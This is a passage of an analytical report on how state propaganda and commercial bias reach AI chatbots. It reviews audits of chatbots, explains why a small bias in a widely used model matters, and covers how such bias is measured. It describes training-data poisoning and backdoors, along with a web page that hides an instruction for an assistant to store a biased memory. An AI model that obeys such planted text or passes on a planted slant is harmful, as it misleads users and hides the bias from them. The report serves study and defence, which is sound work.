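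The model reproduced almost all of the wording of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Presumably Meta's filters removed them, or each page appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorise it.

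Common Crawl also missed some state media content by chance. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names, built many of its pages so that the text loads only when a browser runs a script. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it saved empty pages. Glassbridge also hosts paid press releases on plainer pages, and Common Crawl captured some of those. The model could almost reproduce one about a Chinese state television documentary on the Iraq War.

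### What audits of chatbots have found

Most public evidence about chatbots comes from audits, in which researchers ask them questions related to propaganda and score the answers. The audits' headline figures range from alarming to fairly reassuring.

The best-known result comes from *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, which Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) wrote for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They found that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time.

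*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, examined the sources chatbots cite rather than the claims they make. In October and November 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, ending each with an instruction to cite sources. State-aligned media appeared in 57% of the answers.

The British think tank Demos tested how chatbots handle claims from a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. The EU and the United States have imposed sanctions on the group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Demos took 50 claims from ten of the group's articles and questioned five models about them in English, French and German. The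 models endorsed the material, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers. They discussed the subject without warning the user about the source in another 30.9%, and rejected the false claims in some way in 52%.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes the most recent audit, which also had the most encouraging results. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots on 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time.

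| Audit | Questions | Systems | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | Ten AI tools | Answers that repeated the claim | 33% |
| FDD, March 2026 | About 180 on three conflicts, most with a slanted wording | Three chatbots | Answers that cited any state-aligned source | 57% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | Five models | Answers that endorsed the material or treated it as legitimate | 16.6% |
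| NPR, August 2026 | 30 on 15 false claims from three countries | Six chatbots | Answers that debunked the claim | About 75% |

### Why the audits disagree

Unlike the other figures, FDD's 57% is the share of answers that linked to any state-aligned outlet, whatever the answers said. One of FDD's questions asked for Russia's stated justifications for invading Ukraine, and a good answer might well link to a Russian source. FDD's list of state-aligned media also includes China's foreign ministry and several Chinese embassies, which are sensible sources for what China's government has said.

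FDD also classes Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, as state-aligned propaganda. The memo says the models directed users to Al Jazeera 52% of the time and cited it 228 times in all. Three models answering about 180 questions each would give about 540 answers, of which 228 citations could cover at most 42%, so the 52% may count questions on which at least one model cited it. A speaker in FDD's event transcript, *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), gives 52% as the share of answers that cited any state-aligned source. By either count, someone who considers Al Jazeera an ordinary news organisation would get a much lower total.

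Pravda and the Russian state news agency TASS appeared among the citations for 20% of neutrally worded questions on Ukraine. Claude, for instance, cited Pravda when asked for the latest casualty figures. The answers were often more balanced than the pages they linked to, so the citations may mainly harm users who follow the links to check an answer.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found Kremlin-attributed sources in almost a quarter of answers to questions designed to elicit pro-Russian views, compared with just over 10% for neutral questions. NPR asked about each claim twice, once neutrally and once as though it were true. For example, the researchers asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, and all six corrected the mistake. Leading questions test whether a chatbot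 will contradict its user, so they are weaker evidence of what it tells someone with no opinion.

Auditors also differ in how they treat evasive answers. For one of its monthly reports, NewsGuard (2025) tested 11 chatbots and found false information in 28% of 330 answers and no real answer in another 12%. It added the two together and reported a fail rate of 40%.

This choice can reverse a trend. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reports that false answers in NewsGuard's audits rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. By the first measure, chatbots got almost twice as bad. Adding refusals to false answers gives

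**18% + 31% = 49% in 2024, and 35% + 0% = 35% in 2025**

so by the other measure they improved. Both descriptions are accurate. The chatbots had started to answer questions they used to avoid, and got some right and some wrong.

NPR counted an answer as successful only if it corrected the false claim at the beginning, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed this test when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. If NPR had given credit for any caveat, the rate of successful answers would have been higher than 75%.

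Some results don't apply to the chatbots most people use. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a model that was available only to developers and has since been retired. Mistral also said that the study had tested a raw model rather than its finished product. The Demos figures might therefore be too high or too low for the chatbots people use. When FDD repeated some of its questions through the developers' interface, the models cited Pravda only about a fifth as often as in the ordinary chat window.

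All of these audits use questions about subjects chosen because propagandists write about them. Google complained that the questions in the NPR test were rare and did not represent normal use. This is a fair objection to treating the results as the share of all answers that contain propaganda. A model that fails on 25% of questions about planted falsehoods could fail far less often on ordinary questions about Ukraine, and even less often across everything people ask.

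The audits also lack a clean baseline. Pravda mostly copies material from elsewhere, so a chatbot that repeats one of its claims may have found the claim on RT or social media, and might have repeated it even if Pravda did not exist. The 33% figure therefore does not measure how much the network changed the chatbots' answers.

NPR came closest to a useful comparison by putting the same questions to four search engines. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false claim, and a chatbot answer as a failure if it did not challenge the claim at all. By these standards, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the false claims they covered. Microsoft Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those summaries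 failed.

### When little else is available

Propaganda can appear in chatbot answers even when the propagandist has no skill. A chatbot that searches the web relies on the pages it finds, and on some questions it finds little except propaganda. When someone invents a story, the first pages about it come from the inventor and from people repeating it. Most news organisations never write about the story because the events in it did not happen.

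NPR reports on a working paper in which Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often on topics where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers also found that models may answer questions on such topics much better once their training data includes fact-checking articles.

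The supply of state media text varies by language. When asked in English how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. According to NewsGuard, DeepSeek answered a similar question in Mandarin by citing the Russian outlet Sputnik's Mandarin site and repeating the claim that more than a third of the population had signed. This example can't isolate the effect of language, because the two companies may also have trained their models to treat China differently. Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) describes a separate NewsGuard audit in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time.

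Chatbots also can't always reach the reliable coverage that exists. FDD cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream that found 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their articles. Many of these sites also charge readers. State broadcasters usually do neither, because their governments pay them to reach as many people as possible. A chatbot may therefore find few good articles on a subject that has thousands. This would explain why Al Jazeera, with more than a million free articles, appears so often even on questions about Taiwan.

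Claude cited Pravda for casualty figures in the war in Ukraine, a widely covered subject, so a scarcity of other sources can't be the whole explanation. The first 100 results of an ordinary Google search for the same question contained no Pravda pages, though Claude uses a different search tool, which may rank sources differently. Carl Miller, who worked on the Demos report, told Nilsson-Julien that the fake human rights group surrounds its articles with technical details that make them more visible to AI systems. If he is right, such details can help a site compete even where other sources exist.

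The two explanations also fit together, because a propagandist can choose subjects that few other sources cover. If the propagandist invents a claim about a minor official, few reliable sources will have addressed it. But few people will ask about that official unless the story spreads by other means, so the claims that are easiest to plant often reach the fewest users. To change answers about the war as a whole, a network would have to compete with much more text from other sources.

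### Learned in training or found in a search

A slanted answer can look the same whether the model learned the slant in training or picked it up from a page it had just read. Asking again with web access turned off can help distinguish the two. If the slant disappears, the retrieved pages probably caused it. If it remains, it comes from the weights or the system prompt. The test works poorly for recent events, because without the web the model may know nothing about them.

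The memorisation tests and the Llama experiment by Waight and colleagues provide evidence about the weights, while most of the chatbot audits provide more evidence about retrieval. The false claims in the NPR test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so the chatbots probably had to look up many of them. Meduza attributed the problem to training data in the title of its article on NewsGuard's first Pravda audit, but the share of false answers alone can't establish that. A chatbot that had never trained on a Pravda article could still repeat one it found in a search.

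A company can block a site to stop its pages from affecting a chatbot's answers through search, but text that the model has already trained on can influence answers even when the chatbot doesn't search. In experiments, further training on clean text weakened planted biases, although it did not always remove them, so DFRLab is probably overstating the problem when it says that the only remedy at that point is to retrain the model from scratch.

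Blocking websites works less well for training data than for retrieval, even when it is done before training. A company can stop its search tool from citing Pravda by blocking about 150 web addresses, although new sites may replace them. The same list would catch less of Pravda's text in training data because other sites may have copied it, as they had with most of the Chinese state text in CulturaX.

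Bias from a retrieved web page reaches only the users whose questions lead the chatbot to that page, which may not be everyone who asks about the subject. Search tools can return different pages for slightly different wordings and on different days. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also use different search tools, so a page that ranks highly in one may not appear in the others. Bias from training data is spread more evenly across users, because every copy of the model has the same weights.

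### Commercial steering and stored memory

Companies want to influence chatbots for the same reasons they wanted to influence search engines. Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, means designing web content so that AI systems will find and cite it. Hannah Perry of Demos told Nilsson-Julien that marketers now write material for language models and edit existing content on sites such as Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Much of this is ordinary marketing, as when a printer company publishes clear specifications that help a chatbot answer accurately. It is closer to an attack if the company pays people to praise its printers on Reddit under false names, so that the chatbot treats the posts as customers' opinions.

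Miller is concerned that GEO firms, which have a strong commercial incentive, are developing methods that a hostile state could easily adopt. Demos does not accuse the firms of working for governments. Brands could also copy propaganda sites, since a site layout that helps propaganda reach a crawler would work equally well for a brand.

DFRLab found that commercial text gets into model weights. Llama 3.1 405B Base could recall a company's phone number and web address when given the company's name from a paid press release. The releases came from public relations firms linked to Glassbridge and had passed Meta's quality checks. This doesn't show that the model would recommend the company, and the audits of propaganda did not test product advice. The best evidence that planted text can change a model's preference between brands comes from controlled pretraining experiments, in which most of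 the effect disappeared after instruction tuning.

An attacker could also use stored memory to bias an assistant's answers to an individual user. Some assistants save notes about a user, such as their job or favourite cuisine, and read them before later conversations. A web page could contain a hidden instruction to remember a certain shop as trustworthy. If the assistant obeyed, the note could bias its advice long after the user had closed the page, while the company's weights, system prompt and search results would all look normal.

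A bias of this kind affects only people whose assistants saved the note, unlike the global bias from a slanted system prompt. An attacker would have to reach users one at a time, although a popular page could reach many of them. The bias could affect answers on many subjects, because the assistant may consult the same note for each. Memory can also distort an audit, since earlier questions may influence later answers. FDD's researchers used separate accounts for each model, conflict and slant, and started a new chat for every question. This made their results easier to interpret but less typical of regular use, in which an assistant may remember months of conversations.

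## Why wide deployment makes a small bias matter

A bias in a popular model can change many more decisions than a note planted in one user's assistant, even if only a small share of users act on the bias, because the model answers so many people.

### Counting changed decisions

The number of decisions a bias changes each week is roughly the product of four quantities:

**D = A × q × t × f**

A is the number of answers the model gives in a week, q is the share of those that are answers to affected questions, t is the tilt, and f is the share of people who act differently because their answer changed. Someone who had already decided to buy an HP printer doesn't count towards f. A broader bias usually has a higher q, but q also depends on what people ask. A bias on one popular question can affect more answers than a bias on a hundred obscure ones.

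As an illustration, suppose an assistant has 1.2 billion weekly users and 1% of them ask an affected question once a week, such as whether to buy an HP or an Epson printer. They receive 12 million answers. A tilt of 2.6 percentage points switches about 312,000 of those answers from one brand to the other. If 5% of the people who get a switched answer follow it, the bias changes about 15,600 decisions a week:

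**1,200,000,000 × 1% × 2.6% × 5% = 15,600**

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1.2 billion | Assumed, a little above OpenAI's published totals |
| Share who ask an affected question | 1% | Assumed |
| Tilt | 2.6 points | Measured by Graf and colleagues, in a small research model choosing between prepared answers |
| Share who follow a switched answer | 5% | Assumed |

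OpenAI announced in 2026 that its models had more than one billion active users, CTV News reported. Earlier that year, it had counted more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and with 900 million, the same calculation gives 11,700 decisions. The other three inputs are much less certain, and an error in any of them changes the result in proportion. If only 0.5% of people followed a switched answer, the bias would change 1,560 decisions a week.

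The 15,600 people are about one in 770 of those who asked. None of them would have much reason to suspect anything, and a customer survey would probably miss the effect. But if each printer cost $150, the bias would move about $2.3 million of sales a week from one company to the other.

The calculation assumes the bias reverses a small number of answers. A model could instead word all 12 million answers slightly more warmly towards HP. The total effect would be the same if people responded in proportion to the strength of the bias. If they followed only clear recommendations, the warmer wording would have much less effect.

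Exposure matters so much because it varies more than the other factors do. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay by Ben Tappin, points out that widely seen online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The same argument applies to biased models. A research model with the same 2.6-point tilt but only 1,000 weekly users would change about one decision every year and a half.

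A bias also changes more decisions if it covers more subjects. A bias that covered ten equally popular subjects instead of one would change ten times as many decisions, although it would be easier to find.

### Why shared errors don't cancel

Advisers can be biased even without an attacker. One shop assistant may dislike Epson because of a printer that broke, and another may earn a bonus for selling Epson. These biases partly cancel across many independent advisers, but a bias that all the advice shares does not cancel.

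Suppose n people each receive advice. The error in each person's advice is b + e, where b is a tilt common to everyone and e is a scattered error that differs from person to person. The scattered errors are independent, average zero and have a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. The typical error in the average advice is then

**√(b² + σ²/n)**

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero while the first stays the same. The table uses a scattered error of 20 points and a common tilt of 2.6 points.

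| People advised | Typical error of the average, no common tilt | Typical error of the average, common tilt of 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2.6 |

A small bias adds almost nothing to the error for one buyer, but it accounts for nearly all of the error across a million buyers, because random errors mostly cancel out. A bias can therefore be too small for any user to notice and still shift a company's sales or the result of a close vote.

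Independent advisers' errors cancel out only in the total. People who get bad advice still buy the wrong printer, but about as many wrongly choose HP as wrongly choose Epson, so neither company gains. An attacker needs errors that favor the same company, and can produce them by biasing a single model that millions of people consult.

Errors can also be shared without always favouring one side. A model might overrate HP on one question and Epson on the next, but everyone who uses it makes the same mistakes. If the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of ρ, then N advisers are worth only

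**N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)**

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this correlation by having AI agents forecast the answers to 50 questions. For agents running on the same model, it was 0.679 on average, so ten of them were worth about 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.679) ≈ 1.4 independent forecasters. The figure ranged from 1.2 for a Mistral model to 1.6 for a Llama model.

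Ten agents trading together got 67.6% of the questions right, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. This suggests that nine more copies of the same model added little or nothing. It doesn't show that the group did worse, because the gap is smaller than the 5.2-point margin of error on the group's score.

The theory behind this concern comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 work on what they called algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises it as a claim that errors become perfectly correlated when several institutions use the same model. Language models' errors are less than perfectly correlated because the models can answer the same question differently on each attempt. This variation makes some errors differ between answers, but it doesn't remove a bias in the average answer.

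### One model behind many products

Use of AI assistants is heavily concentrated. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT gets six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app. It also claims that people spend four times as long on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined, which would be 80% of the total time. That share is doubtful, because OpenAI also says people spend four times as long on ChatGPT as on the second-largest app alone. Both claims can be true only if that app accounts for nearly all of the remaining time.

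These totals leave out people who use a model without knowing it. Other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products through its developer service, which processes more than 15 billion tokens a minute. A shopping site, a school's homework helper and a bank's customer service desk might all rely on the same model. Distillation can also spread a bias to models that other companies train.

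One bias may not reach all of a company's users, because the company usually offers several models at once and replaces them often. Each operator also adds its own system prompt, so a bank's assistant may refuse to discuss printers at all. The illustration holds only if all 1.2 billion users use models with the same bias.

Sharing a model can be especially harmful when several organisations judge the same person. Suppose each of three employers wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If they judge independently, 0.8% of good applicants are rejected by all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all rely on one model that gives each applicant the same verdict every time, 20% are. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared scoring rule can leave society worse off than noisier independent judges, even when it looks like the best choice for each employer.

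The same paper describes research by Bommasani and others that supports extending this concern to products built on the same underlying model or training data. It also cites a more mixed result from Peng and Garg (2024), who studied markets in which applicants and institutions choose each other. They found that shared judgements can help applicants identify realistic matches, but also make outcomes more variable for the applicants most at risk.

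### How alike different companies' models are

Several studies suggest that models from different companies have a lot in common, so people who use different assistants could still share one bias. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that model-written book reviews covered a much narrower range of opinion than the reviews in their source data, and were overwhelmingly positive.

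*IssueBench* (2025) tested how models write about politics. It combined 212 issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates taken from real users' writing requests to make about 2.5 million prompts. The models showed very similar biases on the vast majority of issues.

Whether answers agree too much depends on what they are compared with. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known paper that had found models giving nearly the same answers to open-ended requests. The earlier paper's main example was that metaphors for time fell into two groups, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that several methods of analysis contradicted this. The earlier paper had also compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, though two metaphors for time will naturally resemble each other more than either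 resembles a recipe. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the wider concern is justified.

A more general objection comes from *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), whose estimates of excess agreement between models almost disappeared under some choices of baseline, models and questions. These choices matter partly because two models that both answer easy questions correctly will often agree without having influenced each other.

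This dispute concerns ordinary similarity between models. An attacker who edits one company's system prompt or example answers doesn't change its competitors' models, but several developers may collect the same poisoned web pages. The most widely shared bias would therefore probably come from such pages, although post-training may weaken it.

### Assistants with a hidden slant

The last factor in the product is whether people act on a slanted answer. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments in which researchers hide a strong slant in an assistant and then measure its users' opinions.

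*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The researchers gave the others a writing aid based on GPT-3, set to argue for one side, which suggested how to continue their sentences. People with the favourable aid were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good. In a later survey of their own opinions, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. The critical aid had a similar effect in the opposite direction.

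Few people noticed the slant. Of those whose writing aid supported their own view, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose aid opposed their view. Laziness doesn't fully explain the effect on their writing, because people who spent four to six minutes on the task also wrote posts that differed depending on which aid they had.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested conversations rather than writing suggestions. Its 299 participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans, each divided a city budget among four services, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then revised it. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative version added 5.5 percentage points of the budget to veterans' services and cut 5.7 from education. Republicans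 who talked to the liberal version added 5.0 points to education and cut 6.6 from public safety.

Just over half of the people who used a biased model recognised the bias, but they seemed to be influenced as much as those who didn't. This is only weak evidence that awareness offers no protection, because the groups were small and the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the bias. People who said they knew more than average about AI were somewhat less affected on a few measures.

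Both experiments used strong slants. Jakesch and colleagues say they chose a strong slant to explore what such models could do, and independent readers judged that 86% of the complete sentences the writing aid suggested supported its assigned side. Fisher and colleagues told their models which side to take on particular topics. Neither experiment tested whether the new opinions lasted.

A slant can influence people without false claims or open partisanship. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had 336 people consult either a neutral chatbot or one that framed American defence spending in terms of particular values. People who used a value-framed chatbot changed their budget choices significantly compared with those who used a neutral one. The experiment covered a single policy, so results might differ for other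 topics.

### Models told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three much larger experiments on models explicitly told to change people's minds. In these, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Models simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved people's agreement with a statement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Models told to give plenty of facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points.

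Training or instructing a model to persuade could increase its persuasiveness more than making it larger could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

A separate trial, published in *Nature* in 2025, tested whether chatbots could change people's views of election candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her. The Spokesman-Review reported that the researchers had told the chatbots to win support for a candidate, and that the trial also covered recent elections in Canada and Poland.

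*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who researched the issues in advance and competed for cash prizes. Models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Debaters who were coached on the model's methods still trailed by 4.1 points.

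The models also affected how much people donated. In the last experiment, each participant could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a model gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to a professional fundraiser.

Speed and quantity seem to explain much of the advantage. Models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made them write replies as short and as slow as the coached debaters', the models made about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters. People also couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. A planted falsehood may therefore be as persuasive as a true statement if the model presents it in the same way.

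These trials show that a model can be very persuasive when someone asks it to be, but they are poor evidence about a model that recommends HP slightly more often than it should. Such a model might write one paragraph and mention the other brand fairly. It doesn't gather dozens of facts for one side or answer every objection.

### From persuasion to a slight slant

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured much of the difference between these two kinds of influence in an online shopping experiment. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book from a large catalogue. They had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The researchers promoted the sponsored books in five ways. The detection score measures how accurately people identified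 the promoted books, and people who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How people met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
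| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |

Listing the books first is the closest of the five to a slight slant. It raised the sponsored share 6.8 points above chance, to 26.8%, whereas telling the model to promote the books raised it 41.2 points. The 26.8% share did not differ significantly from the share under ordinary search, so a chatbot that only reorders its suggestions may have no more influence than a search engine that does the same.

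The 6.8 points also give a rough check on the printer example's assumption that 5% of people follow a switched recommendation. If reordering the options changes about 7% of choices, 5% is plausible. But these readers had to choose a book and paid nothing for it, while someone spending $150 on a printer may read more reviews. On the other hand, a written recommendation may influence people more than a place at the top of a list.

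Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, compared GPT-4o's summaries of historical events with Wikipedia's in a study of 1,912 participants. The default summaries, which nobody had instructed the model to slant, influenced social and political opinions, according to Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026). Yale describes the effects as modest but says they could build up. The study is closer to everyday use than the persuasion trials are, although it tested a model's ordinary bias rather than one that an attacker had planted.

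Fisher and colleagues found a similar effect by accident. On topics that liberals usually support, their neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. The topics were obscure, such as a wildlife law from 1900, and participants may have had few fixed opinions on them. The result suggests that a model without partisan instructions can still shift people's opinions, particularly when they know little about the subject.

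*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) examined the same possibility in an election. It found that models favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and that versions not post-trained as assistants did so less. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that general-purpose chatbots can shift political views.

None of these experiments measured what users did when a model had a planted tilt of two or three points. In such an experiment, if a 2.6-point tilt changed the choices of 5% of the people who got a switched answer, the choices of people using the tilted model would differ from those of people using an unmodified one by 0.13 percentage points. Reliably detecting a difference that small in a choice between two popular brands would take more than two million participants in each group.

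### Small effects, fading effects and second opinions

Political opinions may be hard to change, and laboratory results may exaggerate what happens outside. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this. They note that their conversations with paid participants lasted a median of 14 minutes, which would be hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that people's limited attention has always restricted mass persuasion. They also point out that a persuasive model still has to reach its audience. This is much easier for a biased assistant, because its users start the conversation themselves.

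The direction of the slant may also matter. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes a trial with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 could weaken existing attitudes but not strengthen them. If product preferences work the same way, an attacker might do better by making a rival's customers doubtful than by making its own customers more loyal.

The harm also depends on what buyers would have read instead. A buyer who didn't ask a chatbot might have relied on HP's own advertising, which is far more slanted than an assistant with a two-point bias. Even the biased assistant could then leave buyers better informed overall. The attacker still gains, because sales are higher than they would be without the attack.

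Persuasion does fade. In the 2025 trials, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. In the 2026 experiments, the models' effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, so about a seventh remained. By then, the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers found no remaining effect on a new decision to donate.

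The effect seems to fade more slowly as time passes. If people kept only 40% of it from one month to the next, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but a seventh remained. This comparison is rough because the two sets of trials used different models and participants.

Fading matters less when people act soon after they get the answer. Someone who asks which printer to buy may order one the same day, and a slanted summary of a job application may do its harm within the hour. It matters more for a vote that is months away. Even then, people who use the same assistant regularly may meet the bias again before the earlier effect has gone. If someone had one slanted conversation a month and 40% of the effect survived each month, the combined effect would level off at

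**1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7**

times the effect of a single conversation. That assumes the effects simply add up. People might instead grow used to the arguments, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that future work should test repeated conversations.

Second opinions are probably the best protection of the three, if they are independent. If 40% of users checked an answer elsewhere and checking always undid the bias, the 15,600 changed decisions would fall to 9,360. But users have little reason to check advice that seems balanced. The experiments with slanted assistants limited people to a single tool, so they don't measure how often users would check elsewhere.

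Consulting several sources may not help if one system chooses them. A search engine offers many pages to compare, but most people read the ones near the top. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* tested the effect of search rankings that favoured one answer to a disputed question, whether people are born gay or choose to be. In the groups with biased rankings, the number of people who held the favoured view rose from 135 before searching to 159 afterwards, an increase of 17.8%.

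A second chatbot is also a limited check, because it may run on the same model under another name, or its developer may have trained it on the same poisoned pages. A review by someone who has tested both printers is a better check, provided that person didn't have a chatbot write it.

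## How such a bias is measured

A bias of two or three points is too small to notice in conversation, so testers have to compare average scores. They put the same questions to the suspect model and a clean baseline, and score all the answers by the same rule. The way they ask the questions, the scoring method and the number of answers they collect can each change the result by more than the bias itself.

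### Asking the questions

A tester who suspects that an assistant favours HP over Epson should ask some questions that name both brands, some that ask for a good printer without naming any, and some about scanners, laptops or kettles, to show how far the bias extends. The tester should also word each question in several ways, because users will, and because a model may answer two wordings differently.

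The order of the options also affects the result. If a model picks the first brand listed 60% of the time, a tester who always writes "HP or Epson" will record a preference for HP that doesn't exist. Listing each brand first in half the questions brings HP's average back to 50%.

Even the same wording can produce different answers, because assistants normally choose each token partly at random. Testers can remove most of this randomness by setting the temperature, which controls it, to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. This makes a test easier to repeat but can distort a small bias. Suppose a single token decides which of two brands the model names, and poisoning raises the chance of HP from 52% to 55%. At temperature zero, the clean and poisoned models both name HP every time, so the test misses the bias. If the chance rises from 49% to 51% instead, HP goes from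 never being named to always being named. Several answers at the normal temperature give a better estimate of what users see.

Both models also need the same system prompt and the same web access. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that system prompts can appreciably change how even-handed a model is.

### Three ways to score an answer

The first kind of score doesn't require the model to write anything. Graf and colleagues asked, for example, whether pilots prefer flying Boeing or Airbus planes, and prepared two replies that were identical except that the company names had changed places. A language model assigns a probability to every token, so testers can work out how likely it finds a whole reply:

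**log P(reply) = log P(first token) + log P(second token) + …**

Each token's probability depends on the question and the tokens before it. The model scores 1 if it assigns a higher probability to the reply that favours the attacker's company, and 0 otherwise. This can reveal a preference that the model would rarely state. Even clean models don't average exactly 50%, perhaps because some company names are more common in web text.

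Researchers can also let the model write freely and count the answers that name the attacker's choice. Fu and colleagues did this for names such as Tesla, then subtracted the rate for a model trained the same way on clean data. If the clean model mentioned Tesla in 1% of answers and the poisoned one in 7%, the score would be six percentage points. A program can do the counting, but it counts an answer that warns against buying a Tesla the same as one that praises the car.

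Fu and colleagues also scored how well their backdoors stayed hidden when the trigger was absent:

**1 − | mentions by the poisoned model − mentions by the clean model |**

The absolute value removes the sign, so a score of 84% could mean that mentions rose or fell by 16 percentage points. A test for global bias has to keep the sign, because the attacker wants a change in one direction.

A person or another model can rate the overall stance of a long answer. *IssueBench* uses a five-point scale that runs from only positive to only negative, with a separate label for refusals. A blog post that praises AI regulation but briefly mentions its costs would count as mostly positive. Two researchers who labelled 500 answers disagreed on only 14. The model that labelled the rest, Llama 3.1 70B, often confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook a positive answer for a negative one.

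These scores can give different results for the same model. Hillel and colleagues planted votes that changed which financial news the model picked from two prepared answers, but not what it wrote freely. A score could also miss a bias in printer recommendations. If an assistant names both brands in every answer but describes HP more warmly, counting names will show no bias, but a stance rating may show a clear one. Testers should therefore rely most on the score closest to what users receive, and treat a shift in probabilities alone as a reason to investigate further.

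### The trouble with political questionnaires

Many early studies gave language models questionnaires written for people. A popular one, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It places the respondent on two scales, from left to right and libertarian to authoritarian.

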